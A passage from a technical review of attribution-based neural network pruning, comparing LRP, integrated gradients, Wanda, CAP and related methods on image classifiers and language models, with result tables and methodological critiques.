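4. Measure the loss and adjust the scores to lower it.

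Suppose three parts have learned scores of 4, 0 and −4. With a budget of 1, their mask values are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0. With a budget of 2, they are about 1, 0.88 and 0.12. A larger budget raises every mask value but never changes their order, so the parts kept under a smaller budget are also kept under a larger one. One training run therefore ranks all the parts, and an engineer can use that ranking to keep any number of them.

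The method begins as a form of integrated gradients. At the first step all the scores are equal, so with N parts every mask value is k/N. Drawing k at random therefore picks a random point on the straight path from the contrasting input's values to the actual ones. Arora and colleagues prove that, when there are many parts and training uses plain gradient descent, the expected first update is proportional to each part's integrated gradient minus the average over all parts, with points near the middle of the path counting most. After the first update, the mask values differ between parts, and the gradients are measured in networks that increasingly resemble pruned ones.

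In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution led the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find the parts of a language model that produce a given behaviour. Its average score was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked parts, here connections between units, and measures how much higher the model still rates the right token than a wrong one. It divides this gap by the full model's gap and averages the result over different numbers of parts kept.

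A ranking that reproduced the full model's preference at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 means that the selected parts exaggerate that preference. The score is good evidence that the method can separate the connections that support an answer from those that oppose it, but not that the reduced model behaves like the original. The benchmark also replaces the removed parts with values from a contrasting input, which a pruned network doesn't have. To use the method for pruning, an engineer would have to train the mask with zeros in place of those values.

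## How well does attribution-based pruning work on image networks?

Pruning by LRP relevance has preserved the accuracy of image classifiers much better than pruning by simpler scores when the network had to recognise only a few classes and was not fine-tuned afterwards. Fine-tuning usually reduces this advantage. Most of the evidence comes from two studies, one by Yeom and colleagues and one by Hatefi and colleagues, which tested networks designed between 2012 and 2020. Those networks are small by current standards, so the comparisons between scores matter more than the accuracies.

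### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Yeom and colleagues took four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and retrained each one for several smaller tasks. They then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring 5% of the filters and fine-tuned what was left. They compared LRP's positive-only rule with weight size, the gradient and the first-order Taylor score. For ResNet-50, the accuracies in per cent were:

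| Task (share of filters removed) | Unpruned | Weight size | Gradient | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kinds of scene (55%) | 88.3 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| 8 sports (55%) | 96.2 | 88.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 94.2 |
| Cats and dogs (60%) | 98.4 | 97.0 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 98.0 |
| Oxford Flower 102 (70%) | 77.8 | 51.9 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (30%) | 93.6 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 93.2 |

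LRP's lead was largest on the flower task, which has 102 species. With VGG-16 on the same task and at the same pruning rate, the gap was much smaller, at 74.6% for LRP and 72.1% for the Taylor score. Results hardly differed between scores on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Yeom and colleagues suggest that such pictures contain little fine detail, so the filters that detect it are idle and pruning with any score can remove enough of them. The comparison also holds the number of filters equal, but not the amount of computation. On the flower task, the LRP-pruned ResNet-50 needed about a third more operations than the Taylor-pruned one.

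VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.0% to over 93% after 30% of its filters were removed. Yeom and colleagues suggest that pruning can remove filters for ImageNet classes that don't occur in the new task. The extra training after each pruning step could also explain the gain, especially since it occurred with all four scores.

Fine-tuning makes it hard to judge the scores, because a network with enough remaining capacity can relearn what it lost. Yeom and colleagues say this is why the scores gave such similar results in their experiments with fine-tuning. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, also found that the gaps between scores shrank as they fine-tuned on more data. They cite earlier work in which even random pruning caught up. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) compared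 several newer scores in the same setting and found that they worked only about as well as scoring filters by the size of their weights. Random pruning also did surprisingly well, and the results depended strongly on the length of fine-tuning.

Accuracy also depends on when and how long the network is fine-tuned. Yvinec and colleagues removed 90% of a small network's weights using their integrated-gradients score. With 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at the end, the network reached 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the same number of steps spread over the pruning process, some after each layer, it reached 85.4%, and with 5,000 steps spread this way it reached 90.0%. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between scores in the table above, so a comparison of two published methods may mainly reflect how each team fine-tuned.

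### Accuracy without fine-tuning

Yeom and colleagues also simulated a user who needs only three of ImageNet's classes and has ten pictures of each, which is too few for proper fine-tuning. They deleted the 997 unneeded outputs, scored the filters on the 30 pictures and pruned without further training. They repeated this for 20 random choices of classes.

LRP's lead was much larger here. On ResNet-50, its accuracy was up to 52 percentage points higher than the Taylor score's and up to 30 points higher than weight size's. On VGG-16, the largest leads were 10 and 27 points, respectively. These are the largest gaps across all pruning rates, and the typical gap was smaller. Weight size is at a disadvantage in this test because it ranks the filters in the same order whichever three classes the user wants.

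Telling cats from dogs is easier still, since ImageNet already contains many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat. With ten pictures of each animal, accuracy stayed close to 100% under LRP, and Yeom and colleagues report removing over 99% of the convolutional filters. But in two of the 20 runs on VGG-16, accuracy suddenly dropped at a pruning rate of about 50 to 55% and then recovered, which they investigated but couldn't explain. ResNet-50 tolerated less pruning on three other two-class tasks, which paired aircraft, birds and cars. LRP again allowed the most pruning before accuracy fell, followed by weight size.

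### Different neurons, similar accuracy

In the toy networks of Yeom and colleagues, as described earlier, LRP and weight size chose almost entirely different neurons to remove first. Each network had three layers of 1,000 neurons and sorted points on a plane into two or four classes. Yeom and colleagues measured accuracy after removing 1,000 of the 3,000 neurons. At that point the two sets overlapped by 25% to 42%, while two random sets would overlap by about 33%. So the two scores agreed about as often as random choices would. Yet with five reference samples per class, both kept the networks working:

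| Toy task | Unpruned | Weight size | Gradient | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 99.9 | 99.6 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 99.9 |
| Circle | 100 | 97.1 | 82.2 | 87.2 | 99.9 |
| Four classes | 95.0 | 91.0 | 68.0 | 77.3 | 91.9 |

The gradient and Taylor columns show that it matters which 1,000 neurons an engineer removes, although at least two very different sets work. But LRP needs more than one reference sample per class. With only one, its accuracy on the circle task was 70.2%, far below the 97.1% for weight size, which uses no samples.

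When Yeom and colleagues scored the same neurons on different draws of ten samples per class, LRP ranked mostly the same 250 neurons first for removal (79% to 95% overlap) and mostly the same 250 last (93% to 94%). The complete rankings had a correlation of only about 0.15, so the order in between was close to arbitrary. The gradient and Taylor scores were just as consistent about which neurons to remove first, but the 250 they ranked last overlapped by only 46% to 76%. Yeom and colleagues think this is why pruning with those scores damaged the networks more.

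### Choosing LRP rules for pruning

Hatefi and colleagues looked for LRP rules that prune better than the positive-only rule. They tried different rules in different groups of layers, pruned the network at 20 rates from 0 to 95%, and kept the combination with the highest average accuracy. As before, they used three ImageNet classes with ten reference samples each and did no fine-tuning. The table gives the largest percentage of parts that each network could lose while keeping 95% of its original accuracy. The "input rules" are LRP rules that earlier researchers chose for explaining inputs well.

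| Network and parts removed | Tuned LRP | Input rules | Positive-only rule | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26 | 23 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation, filters | 28 | 23 | 17 | 16 | 5 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 41 | 40 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45 | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Vision transformer, neurons | 57 | 51 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| Vision transformer, attention heads | 66 | 51 | 44 | 39 | 47 |

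Each figure has an error of about 3 percentage points. On attention heads, the positive-only rule therefore did no better than random pruning and possibly worse. An appendix to the paper swaps the two tuned transformer results, giving 66% for neurons and 57% for heads, but the tuned rules beat the positive-only rule either way.

For convolutional networks, the gains required very little tuning. The best choice for three of the four was the epsilon rule in every layer, with filters ranked by the absolute value of their relevance. The input rules also use the epsilon rule in all the convolutional layers, and on both ResNets they did as well as the tuned rules, within the error. So most of the improvement over Yeom and colleagues seems to come from letting negative contributions count in those layers. Hatefi and colleagues chose the rules by accuracy on ImageNet's validation pictures and appear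 to have measured the final results on the same pictures. That would inflate the results for the tuned rules, though probably not by much when the best rule is this simple.

Hatefi and colleagues didn't compare LRP with pruning by weight size because Yeom and colleagues had already found that LRP beats it by a large margin. But Yeom and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so neither study shows whether LRP beats weight size on a vision transformer. Yeom and colleagues also didn't test random pruning, so neither study compares LRP with both baselines. Samek and Lapuschkin worked on both studies, and Samek, Binder and Müller, all from the earlier team, were among the inventors of LRP.

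### Narrow tasks and broad ones

How much of a network can be pruned depends heavily on how many classes it must recognise. Hatefi and colleagues pruned the same networks for three, 100 and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With all 1,000, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with batch normalisation could lose only a couple of per cent of their filters before accuracy fell noticeably. The vision transformer could lose about 20% of its neurons or of its heads. Hatefi and colleagues suggest that it can lose more because it has about 46,000 neurons, roughly ten times the number of filters in either of the other networks.

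Most of what LRP removes in the three-class tests is therefore still useful for other tasks. A filter that responds to dog ears, for example, is needed for ImageNet but not for telling turtles, lizards and vans apart. Finding such filters is useful when a device needs to recognise only certain classes, and *NuWa* (2025) derives small vision transformers for such devices. But a pruning rate from a three-class test is weak evidence of how far an engineer could shrink the same network for general use.

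Fine-tuning can change that limit as well. Yvinec and colleagues removed 50.8% of ResNet-50's weights and retrained the network on all of ImageNet, and its accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%. Removing half the weights requires removing fewer than half the filters, because deleting a filter also deletes the next layer's weights for it. If every layer loses 30% of its filters, about 0.7 · 0.7 = 49% of the weights remain. That share of filters is still far more than a couple of per cent, so a network can learn to do without many of the filters it needs immediately after pruning.

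Yvinec and colleagues also removed single weights. With 80% of the weights removed, their method reached 75.1% accuracy, while an older method that gradually removes the smallest weights during training had reached 76.2%. They also report results without fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where their method reached 93.2% with 75% of the weights removed, against 42.4% for pruning by weight size. However, some of the figures in that comparison are identical to ones the paper gives elsewhere for 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, so it isn't clear which results came without it.

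### How heatmaps change as parts disappear

Accuracy can stay the same while a network starts to rely on different parts of the picture. To check for this, Hatefi and colleagues pruned a vision transformer's attention heads for a task with two breeds of corgi, and compared its heatmaps before and after. In a picture of a corgi next to a cat, most of the positive relevance was on the corgi's head before pruning, with a little negative relevance on the cat. When they pruned with the tuned rules, the background and the cat faded from the heatmap before the corgi's features changed. Random pruning changed the heatmap around the corgi's mouth and ears much earlier, and the positive-only rule did worse than random pruning.

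The change in the heatmaps had a correlation of 0.99 with the network's loss of confidence, so in this example an engineer who tracks confidence would learn little more from them. The heatmaps were more informative about how networks fail when heavily pruned. Hatefi and colleagues pruned ResNet-18 to recognise only box turtles, alligator lizards and moving vans, and found that at high pruning rates the object's surroundings strongly influenced the network's decisions. ResNet-50, pruned for three other classes, stopped relying on the main object.

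*Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* describes earlier work in which moderate pruning made explanations clearer, but heavy pruning damaged both the explanations and the accuracy.

### Pruning as a test of faithfulness

Hatefi and colleagues propose using pruning to evaluate attribution methods. If the scores are faithful, removing the lowest-scoring parts of the network first should do little damage, just as deleting low-scoring pixels should hardly change the output. The test doesn't rely on human judgement of what a good heatmap looks like, and without fine-tuning, its results reflect the original network.

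A method can do well on this test and still explain inputs badly. The rules that pruned the vision transformer best gave noisier heatmaps than the input rules, and did worse when Hatefi and colleagues deleted parts of about 1,000 pictures in order of the parts' scores. With the input rules, 51% of attention heads could be removed, compared with 64% with the plain epsilon rule, which tends to give noisy heatmaps.

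They suggest two reasons why noise matters less inside the network. Scores in the middle layers have passed backwards through fewer layers, so they have picked up less noise. A filter's score is also a sum over many positions, which lets errors cancel. Suppose a filter truly contributes 0.2 at each of 100 positions, and each position's score has an independent error of about 1. A heatmap of those positions would be almost pure noise, but the sum would be about 20 with an error of about 10, which is often enough to separate this filter from one that contributes nothing.

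In the toy networks, LRP and weight size both passed the test while disagreeing about which neurons to remove, so passing doesn't establish that a score correctly describes what each neuron does. The test is also less informative when a network has many redundant parts. The vision transformer could lose 47% of its heads at random, which leaves a good score less room to outperform random pruning.

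### Comparisons by other groups

Ancona and colleagues tested the simpler scores, though they didn't test pruning with LRP. They removed the filters of a VGG-16 one by one, a layer at a time, without fine-tuning, and recorded the average rise in the loss. On CIFAR-10, the rise was 0.47 for weight size, the gradient and the Taylor score, almost the same as the 0.48 for random pruning. It was 0.31 for Shapley values, the method they were proposing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, weight size did better than random pruning, with a rise of 0.19 compared with 0.29, and Shapley values had a rise of 0.11. The scores that Yeom and colleagues used for comparison may therefore be weak baselines on some tasks.

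Ancona and colleagues also pruned two VGG-16 networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for a dataset of 200 bird species. Shapley values did best in all four combinations of task and pruning rate, but second place varied. Random pruning came second on CIFAR-10 when the researchers removed few units, but did poorly on the birds. *Compressing CNN models for resource-constrained systems by channel and layer pruning* (2025) likewise concludes that no score is always best. In *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* (2024), Li, Li and colleagues built a benchmark that tests 16 methods in one framework, which at least removes differences in set-up.

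The Shapley values succeeded partly because Ancona and colleagues ranked units by their average value across pictures plus twice the standard deviation. Some units helped a lot on some pictures and did harm on others, so their average was low even though many pictures depended on them. Adding the standard deviation protected these units and gave much better results than the average alone. For one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, estimating the values from 100 pictures took 4 to 22 seconds on a single graphics processor, which is slow compared with computing a gradient but much faster than training.

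Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs*, independently tested LRP pruning with a few dozen pictures and no retraining. They found that accuracy on one class can collapse while the network still recognises the others. This can happen when LRP starts from the output score. Suppose a pruning step removes a filter that helps to recognise turtles, and the network's score for "turtle" falls by half. Every other turtle filter then gets less relevance, so the next step is more likely to remove those too. Starting from 1 for every reference sample, as Yeom and colleagues do, should weaken this effect, because the total relevance then doesn't depend on the score.

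Yasui and colleagues monitor the harmonic mean of the accuracies for the separate classes, which falls when they become unequal. It is 90% for two classes at 90%, 89% for classes at 100% and 80%, and 0 for classes at 100% and 0%. If a pruning step lowers this mean, their method undoes the step and removes half as many filters. Once the step size is down to one filter, the method tries removing each of up to ten of the lowest-ranked filters and deletes the one whose removal leaves the highest mean. This raised the area under VGG-16's accuracy-versus-pruning-rate curve by about 15% over earlier LRP methods. The result fits the 2025 comparison by Bauvin and colleagues, in which testing each deletion in turn helped far more than the choice of score.

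Some of the newest work on image models chooses what to prune without attribution scores. In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) first group the heads of DINOv2, a general-purpose image transformer, by how similarly they behave. They found that a few heads in the last layers resemble heads much earlier in the network, which suggests redundancy. They then use a learned mask to select heads, and either fine-tune the smaller network or train it to imitate the original. They report saving more computation than RAPTOR, a method that replaces stretches of layers with fewer, repeated ones. Because RAPTOR is their main baseline, the result doesn't show whether a learned mask beats LRP.

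*Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a method designed for language models to remove whole layers without retraining, and finds that redundant layers follow a different pattern in vision transformers than in language models. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) compares four ways of removing single weights from medical image classifiers. Random removal quickly damaged these networks even at low sparsity, unlike in the 2022 study, which removed whole channels. The paper acknowledges that its comparison can't fully separate the effect of the score from that of training, because only some of the four methods train the network after pruning.

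## How well does attribution-based pruning work on language models?

On language models, attribution scores have mostly matched, but not beaten, a score that takes less compute. When half of the individual weights are removed without retraining, LRP does about as well as Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the size of its input and needs no backward pass. Attribution has a larger advantage when whole rows of weights are removed, but the pruned models perform much worse than the originals. At 70% sparsity and above, methods that train the model while pruning it get the best results, and one of the strongest of these still ranks weights by a gradient-based score.

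Most of the studies report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next,

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely tokens. Llama-2-7B, which many pruning papers use, has a perplexity of about 5.5 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

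### Early work on heads and neurons

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large share of a trained transformer's attention heads without much effect on performance. Elena Voita and colleagues argued in the same year that a few specialised heads contribute most to performance and the rest can be pruned. In a preliminary test, however, Mishra deleted one high-ranking head from a small reasoning model, and its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. Deleting a random head from an early layer changed accuracy by less than five percentage points in each of three tries.

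In *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning*, Yang, Jang and colleagues (2022) made a smaller version of T5-base, a model that handles many language tasks, for each of six tasks. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the right answer's probability and summing this over examples of one task. They then removed the lowest-scoring neurons in every layer without retraining. In most cases this preserved accuracy better than removing neurons by the size of their activation, which did no better than random removal. For a sentiment task, ranking neurons with ten labelled examples worked about as well as using all 67,000.

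As a control, Yang and colleagues computed the gradients for random wrong words instead of the right answer. Pruning by these scores sometimes worked about as well, so part of the benefit probably comes from finding neurons that matter for almost any output, rather than for the task specifically.

### Removing half of the weights

Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, extended LRP pruning from filters and heads to single weights. A weight's score is the relevance that LRP sends back along its connection:

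R(wij) = (ai·wij / zj) · Rj

In the small network at (1, 1, 1), the weights into h1 score 4 and 2, and those into h2 score 0.5 and 0.1. The weight gets the whole amount, so the scores don't halve at every layer as they do under the rule of Liu and colleagues. For each unit, the researchers then removed the half of its incoming weights with the smallest absolute scores, which is also how Wanda groups weights. They didn't fine-tune. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests:

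| Method | TinyLlama: perplexity, accuracy | Llama-2-7B: perplexity, accuracy | Llama-3-8B: perplexity, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.98, 48.7% | 5.48, 59.7% | 6.13, 63.9% |
| Weight size | 24.42, 41.4% | 16.13, 51.3% | 206.82, 38.8% |
| Wanda | 11.52, 45.5% | 6.94, 55.9% | 9.86, 57.1% |
| LRP | 11.85, 44.7% | 7.14, 54.7% | 9.82, 55.2% |

Wanda was slightly better in five of the six comparisons, and the difference in perplexity on Llama-3-8B was within the margin of error. Both methods did far better than pruning by weight size.

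The formulas explain why LRP and Wanda give such similar results. For a single token, the factor Rj/zj is the same for every weight into unit j, so LRP ranks those weights by the size of ai·wij, as Wanda does. The methods differ only in how they combine tokens. Wanda counts every token's input equally, while LRP counts a token more if unit j mattered more to the output for that token.

Wanda and LRP rank the weights from x1 and x2 into h1 differently on the earlier ten examples, one at (1, 1, 1) and nine at (0.4, 1, 1). Wanda's scores are 3.12 and 3.16, so it would remove the weight from x1 first. LRP's average scores are 0.4 and 0.2, so it would remove the weight from x2 first. Because h1 is off in the nine examples at (0.4, 1, 1), only the one at (1, 1, 1) contributes to LRP's averages. The choice doesn't matter here, since deleting either weight leaves h1 off in all ten examples.

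The extra factor varies between tokens, which may be why LRP needs more reference samples. Wanda's scores looked much the same whether they came from one sample or 128. LRP was unstable with few samples but kept improving as more were added. With 8,192 samples, it reached a perplexity of 11.35 on TinyLlama, better than Wanda's 11.52. That is 64 times as many samples as in the main comparison, and LRP needs a backward pass for each.

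LRP had a clearer advantage in isolating a single behaviour. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues tested whether OPT, a model with 125 million weights, could still identify which person in a sentence received something after pruning. With each method in its best setting, LRP preserved this ability with fewer weights than Wanda did. They also removed 100 neurons that LRP linked to toxic replies, about 0.3% of the neurons in one type of layer, and the replies became less toxic without worsening perplexity. But they measured toxicity on the same 93 prompts they had used to compute the LRP scores, so the effect on new prompts may be smaller.

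### Masking each attention head

Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), the June 2026 method from *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, measures the rise in loss, Δ, from masking each head, using 128 to 256 problems from each of three tests. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, StrategyQA yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and ARC-Challenge multiple-choice science questions. CAP then turns each head's Δ into a factor between 1 and 10:

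factor = 1 + 9 · (Δ − smallest Δ) / (largest Δ − smallest Δ)

CAP scores each weight by multiplying its size by its head's factor, then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole model. A weight of 0.02 in the most important head scores 0.2, so it ranks above a weight of 0.1 in the least important head.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama-3-8B that follows instructions, the results were:

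| Sparsity and method | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 79.5% | 69.5% | 81.1% | 6.2 |
| 10%, Wanda | 59.5% | 65.0% | 68.7% | 8.4 |
| 10%, CAP | 71.5% | 65.5% | 74.2% | 8.4 |
| 20%, Wanda | 72.1% | 60.5% | 43.9% | 8.7 |
| 20%, CAP | 65.4% | 63.1% | 70.8% | 9.6 |
| 50%, Wanda | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.5% | 55.6 |
| 50%, CAP | 0.5% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 428.2 |

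CAP's 27-point lead on ARC-Challenge at 20% sparsity may not reflect better reasoning. The paper gives no error bars, and Wanda's GSM8K accuracy rises by almost 13 points when twice as many weights are removed, which suggests a lot of noise. The tests also count an answer only if its last line has the required form. Guessing would get about 25% on ARC-Challenge, so a score of 8.5% means that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Such failures may also explain part of the gap at 20% sparsity.

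Wanda may also have performed worse here than it should. Its perplexity at 50% sparsity was 55.6, whereas Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues measured 9.86 for Wanda on the base version of the same model. Different reference samples or a different implementation could explain the difference. On Mistral-7B, the other model in the study, CAP and Wanda differed by at most 1.5 points at 10% and 20% sparsity.

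At 50% sparsity, CAP raised Llama-3's perplexity to 428. The paper attributes this to the feed-forward layers, which have no attention heads. CAP gives every weight in a feed-forward layer the same factor, the average of the neighboring attention heads' factors, so it ranks weights within that layer only by size. Feed-forward layers hold about four fifths of the weights in Llama-3-8B's transformer blocks. In the LRP study, pruning half of that model's weights by size alone raised perplexity to 207.

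The conversion to factors may add to the problem. Suppose the smallest Δ is 0 and one vital head has a Δ of 2. A head with a Δ of 0.1 gets a factor of 1.45, and one with a Δ of 0.01 gets 1.05, so a tenfold difference in measured importance hardly affects the ranking. The paper reports that a few heads in Llama-3 do have a far larger Δ than the rest. Importance is spread more evenly in Mistral, where CAP beat Wanda on all three tests at 50% sparsity, scoring 27.3% on GSM8K compared with Wanda's 11.5%. Even so, the paper recommends CAP only for sparsities of 10% to 30%.

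### Removing whole rows

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of choosing what to remove from five language models. They removed units by deleting rows of the weight tables, and ranked the rows of all layers in one list. After they had set the lowest-ranked 30% to zero, without any retraining, perplexity on WikiText-2 was:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
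|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,000 | 7.2 million | 3.2 billion |
| Weight size | 1.05 million | 7.4 million | 317,000 |
| Wanda, summed over the row | 360,000 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
| Average activation | 140,000 | 65,900 | 188 million |
| LRP | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 229 | 135 |
| Average rank under LRP and integrated gradients | 66 | 187 | 141 |

The attribution methods did better than the simple scores, but none of them left a usable model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best one averaged 39% accuracy on eight tests, compared with 67% before pruning and about 30% for the simple scores. The comparison also puts Wanda at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues designed it to compare the weights into a single unit, not rows from different layers.

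As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B as LRP had, but picked the rows within each layer at random. Perplexity was 459, better than the 830 for LRP's choice of rows. LRP's advantage over the simple scores on this model therefore seems to come from how many rows it removes from each layer. In the same control for integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301 with random rows and 98 with the method's choice, so there the choice of rows mattered as well.

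A score can be stable and still be a poor guide to pruning. Wanda's ranking of rows was almost identical with 8 reference samples and with 128 (a correlation of 0.9998), while LRP's changed more (0.91). Yet the model's performance collapsed when the rows that Wanda ranked lowest were removed.

### Which tokens should the loss cover?

Measuring a head's importance by the rise in loss requires choosing which tokens to compute the loss on. In the November 2026 experiment described earlier, using the final answer instead of the written reasoning lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on one model with 1.5 billion weights. Mishra found a drop of 32.2 points on a second model of that size. Both models lost accuracy in all five repetitions, each of which used a new draw of reference samples.

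The answer tokens carry almost no signal because the reasoning already contains the answer. If the intact model's reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the model can still copy the total after Mishra disables a head that helped with the arithmetic. In the four models tested, the average loss on answer tokens was at most 0.0036, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.6% for the right token. A head that only helps with the arithmetic therefore scores close to zero.

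Deleting the reasoning from the prompt makes the answer hard to predict again, raising the loss by 1.24 to 1.65. But pruning by the resulting scores was about as bad, with accuracy 27.6 and 35.9 points lower than with the reasoning-based ranking. This is probably because heads score highly if they help to guess an answer without working it out, while a reasoning model in use has to write out the working. Pruning heads by the size of their weights also brought accuracy close to zero in all four models.

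The results for two models with 7 billion weights are inconclusive. For one, the answer-based ranking lost 20.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from −7.4 to 38.4. For the other, the difference averaged −1.1 points over three repetitions (−7.2, 22.8 and −18.8). Mishra also checked CAP and found that it doesn't score answers that follow the model's own reasoning, so it avoids this mistake.

### When perplexity misses the damage

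Mishra warns that perplexity can hide the loss of reasoning ability. Perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which are easy, and the model is always given the correct text before the token it has to predict. Suppose a worked solution has 200 tokens, and pruning raises −log p for one crucial digit from 0.1 to 3. The average rises by only 0.0145, and perplexity by about 1.5%. But the model now gives the right digit a probability of 5%, so when it writes its own solution, it will probably get that digit wrong, and every later step will build on the error.

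Mishra's evidence for the effect is weaker than the warning suggests. On one of the 1.5-billion-weight models, the answer-based ranking raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by about 24, so the loss alone made the damage obvious. Loss and accuracy pointed in opposite directions only at 7 billion weights. One model of that size had a lower loss with the answer-based ranking but 20.5 points lower accuracy, and the interval for that accuracy difference includes zero.

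Other studies show milder disagreements between perplexity and accuracy. Pruning Llama-3-8B to 50% sparsity with LRP or Wanda gave practically the same perplexity, but accuracy was 1.9 points lower with LRP. Perplexity is easy to compute and responds to general damage, so it makes sense as an early warning, but it can't replace testing the pruned model on its intended task.

### Neurons too small to measure

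Single neurons have too little effect to rank by direct ablation. In one of the small models, with about 250,000 feed-forward neurons, Mishra found that removing one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, less than the changes of about 0.0001 caused by rounding errors. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the reference samples had a correlation of only 0.06. The correlation rose to 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100, so scores became reproducible only at about that size.

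The effects of removing single neurons also didn't sum to the effect of removing them together. Removing a group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the neurons' separate effects summed to a decrease in all 50. Mishra's explanation is that neurons cancel one another out. A small systematic error in measurements this close to the rounding limit might also contribute.

Gradient-based scores avoid the rounding problem because they don't subtract two nearly equal losses. That makes them reproducible but not necessarily right. Mishra's gradient approximation for single neurons had a correlation of only 0.65 with the measured effects of removal. Pruning can still work despite such errors if the engineer removes thousands of neurons at once and most of them are dispensable, but the scores aren't accurate enough to support a claim about what one particular neuron does.

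Mishra also tried to isolate heads and neurons that matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting each one's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning text. For heads, the new ranking differed from the ordinary one no more than the new rankings from two halves of the data differed from each other. For neurons, removing the top 5% by reasoning-specific score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.98, compared with 1.31 for the top 5% by ordinary importance. Protecting the neurons with the highest ordinary scores is therefore the better way to preserve reasoning.

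### Whole layers, and the effect of the reference samples

Direct ablation is practical for whole layers, since a model may have only about 32 of them. Many researchers have instead used a score that takes less compute, one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. A layer that hardly changes the direction of its input scores near zero. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a layer can still be essential, because later layers may amplify a small change. In the language model OLMo, layer 16 looks unimportant by cosine similarity, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Across three models, the score's correlation with the change in accuracy ranged from −0.46 to only −0.15.

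A layer's measured importance depended strongly on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on a set of math problems but only 1% on a set of programming tasks. In Mistral, removing layer 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on the math problems and lowered it by 6% on the programming tasks. Hinostroza and colleagues report that pruning by measured accuracy beat the other scores they tested, but that the result was sensitive to the reference dataset when they wanted a general-purpose model.

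CAP's developers similarly found that when they took the reference samples from Wikipedia instead of reasoning problems, perplexity stayed about the same but accuracy on math and science questions tended to be lower, although they give no figures. But the reference samples don't have to match the task exactly. Yang and colleagues pruned T5 for one task that involves drawing inferences from text, using scores from another such task, and the model kept its accuracy well.

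### Competing with methods that adjust the weights

All the methods compared so far leave the remaining weights unchanged. SparseGPT, which Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh introduced in 2023, adjusts them to compensate for the weights it removes. It prunes the model one layer at a time and uses second derivatives, following Optimal Brain Surgeon, to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. It doesn't use attribution from the model's final output.

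Newer methods adjust the weights using the loss of the whole model. ELSA optimises the weights and the choice of what to remove together. ETAPS, which Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, proposed in October 2026, alternates between removal and training:

1. Score every remaining weight by its size times its average absolute gradient.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring weights across the whole model.
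3. Train a small, fixed number of the remaining weights, and collect new gradients for all of them in the same backward passes.
4. Repeat for 32 rounds, removing fewer weights and training for longer in the later ones.

With a target of 90%, sparsity reaches 79% halfway through the rounds, but those rounds use only about a quarter of the training steps. On Llama-2-7B, the perplexities on WikiText-2 were:

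| Method | 70% sparsity | 80% | 90% | Accuracy at 90% | Processor-hours at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 77.1 | 2,226 | 6,477 | 32.6% | 0.01 |
| SparseGPT | 27.8 | 119.4 | 1,369 | 32.2% | 0.06 |
| ELSA | 12.4 | 18.0 | 28.0 | 38.4% | 3.24 |
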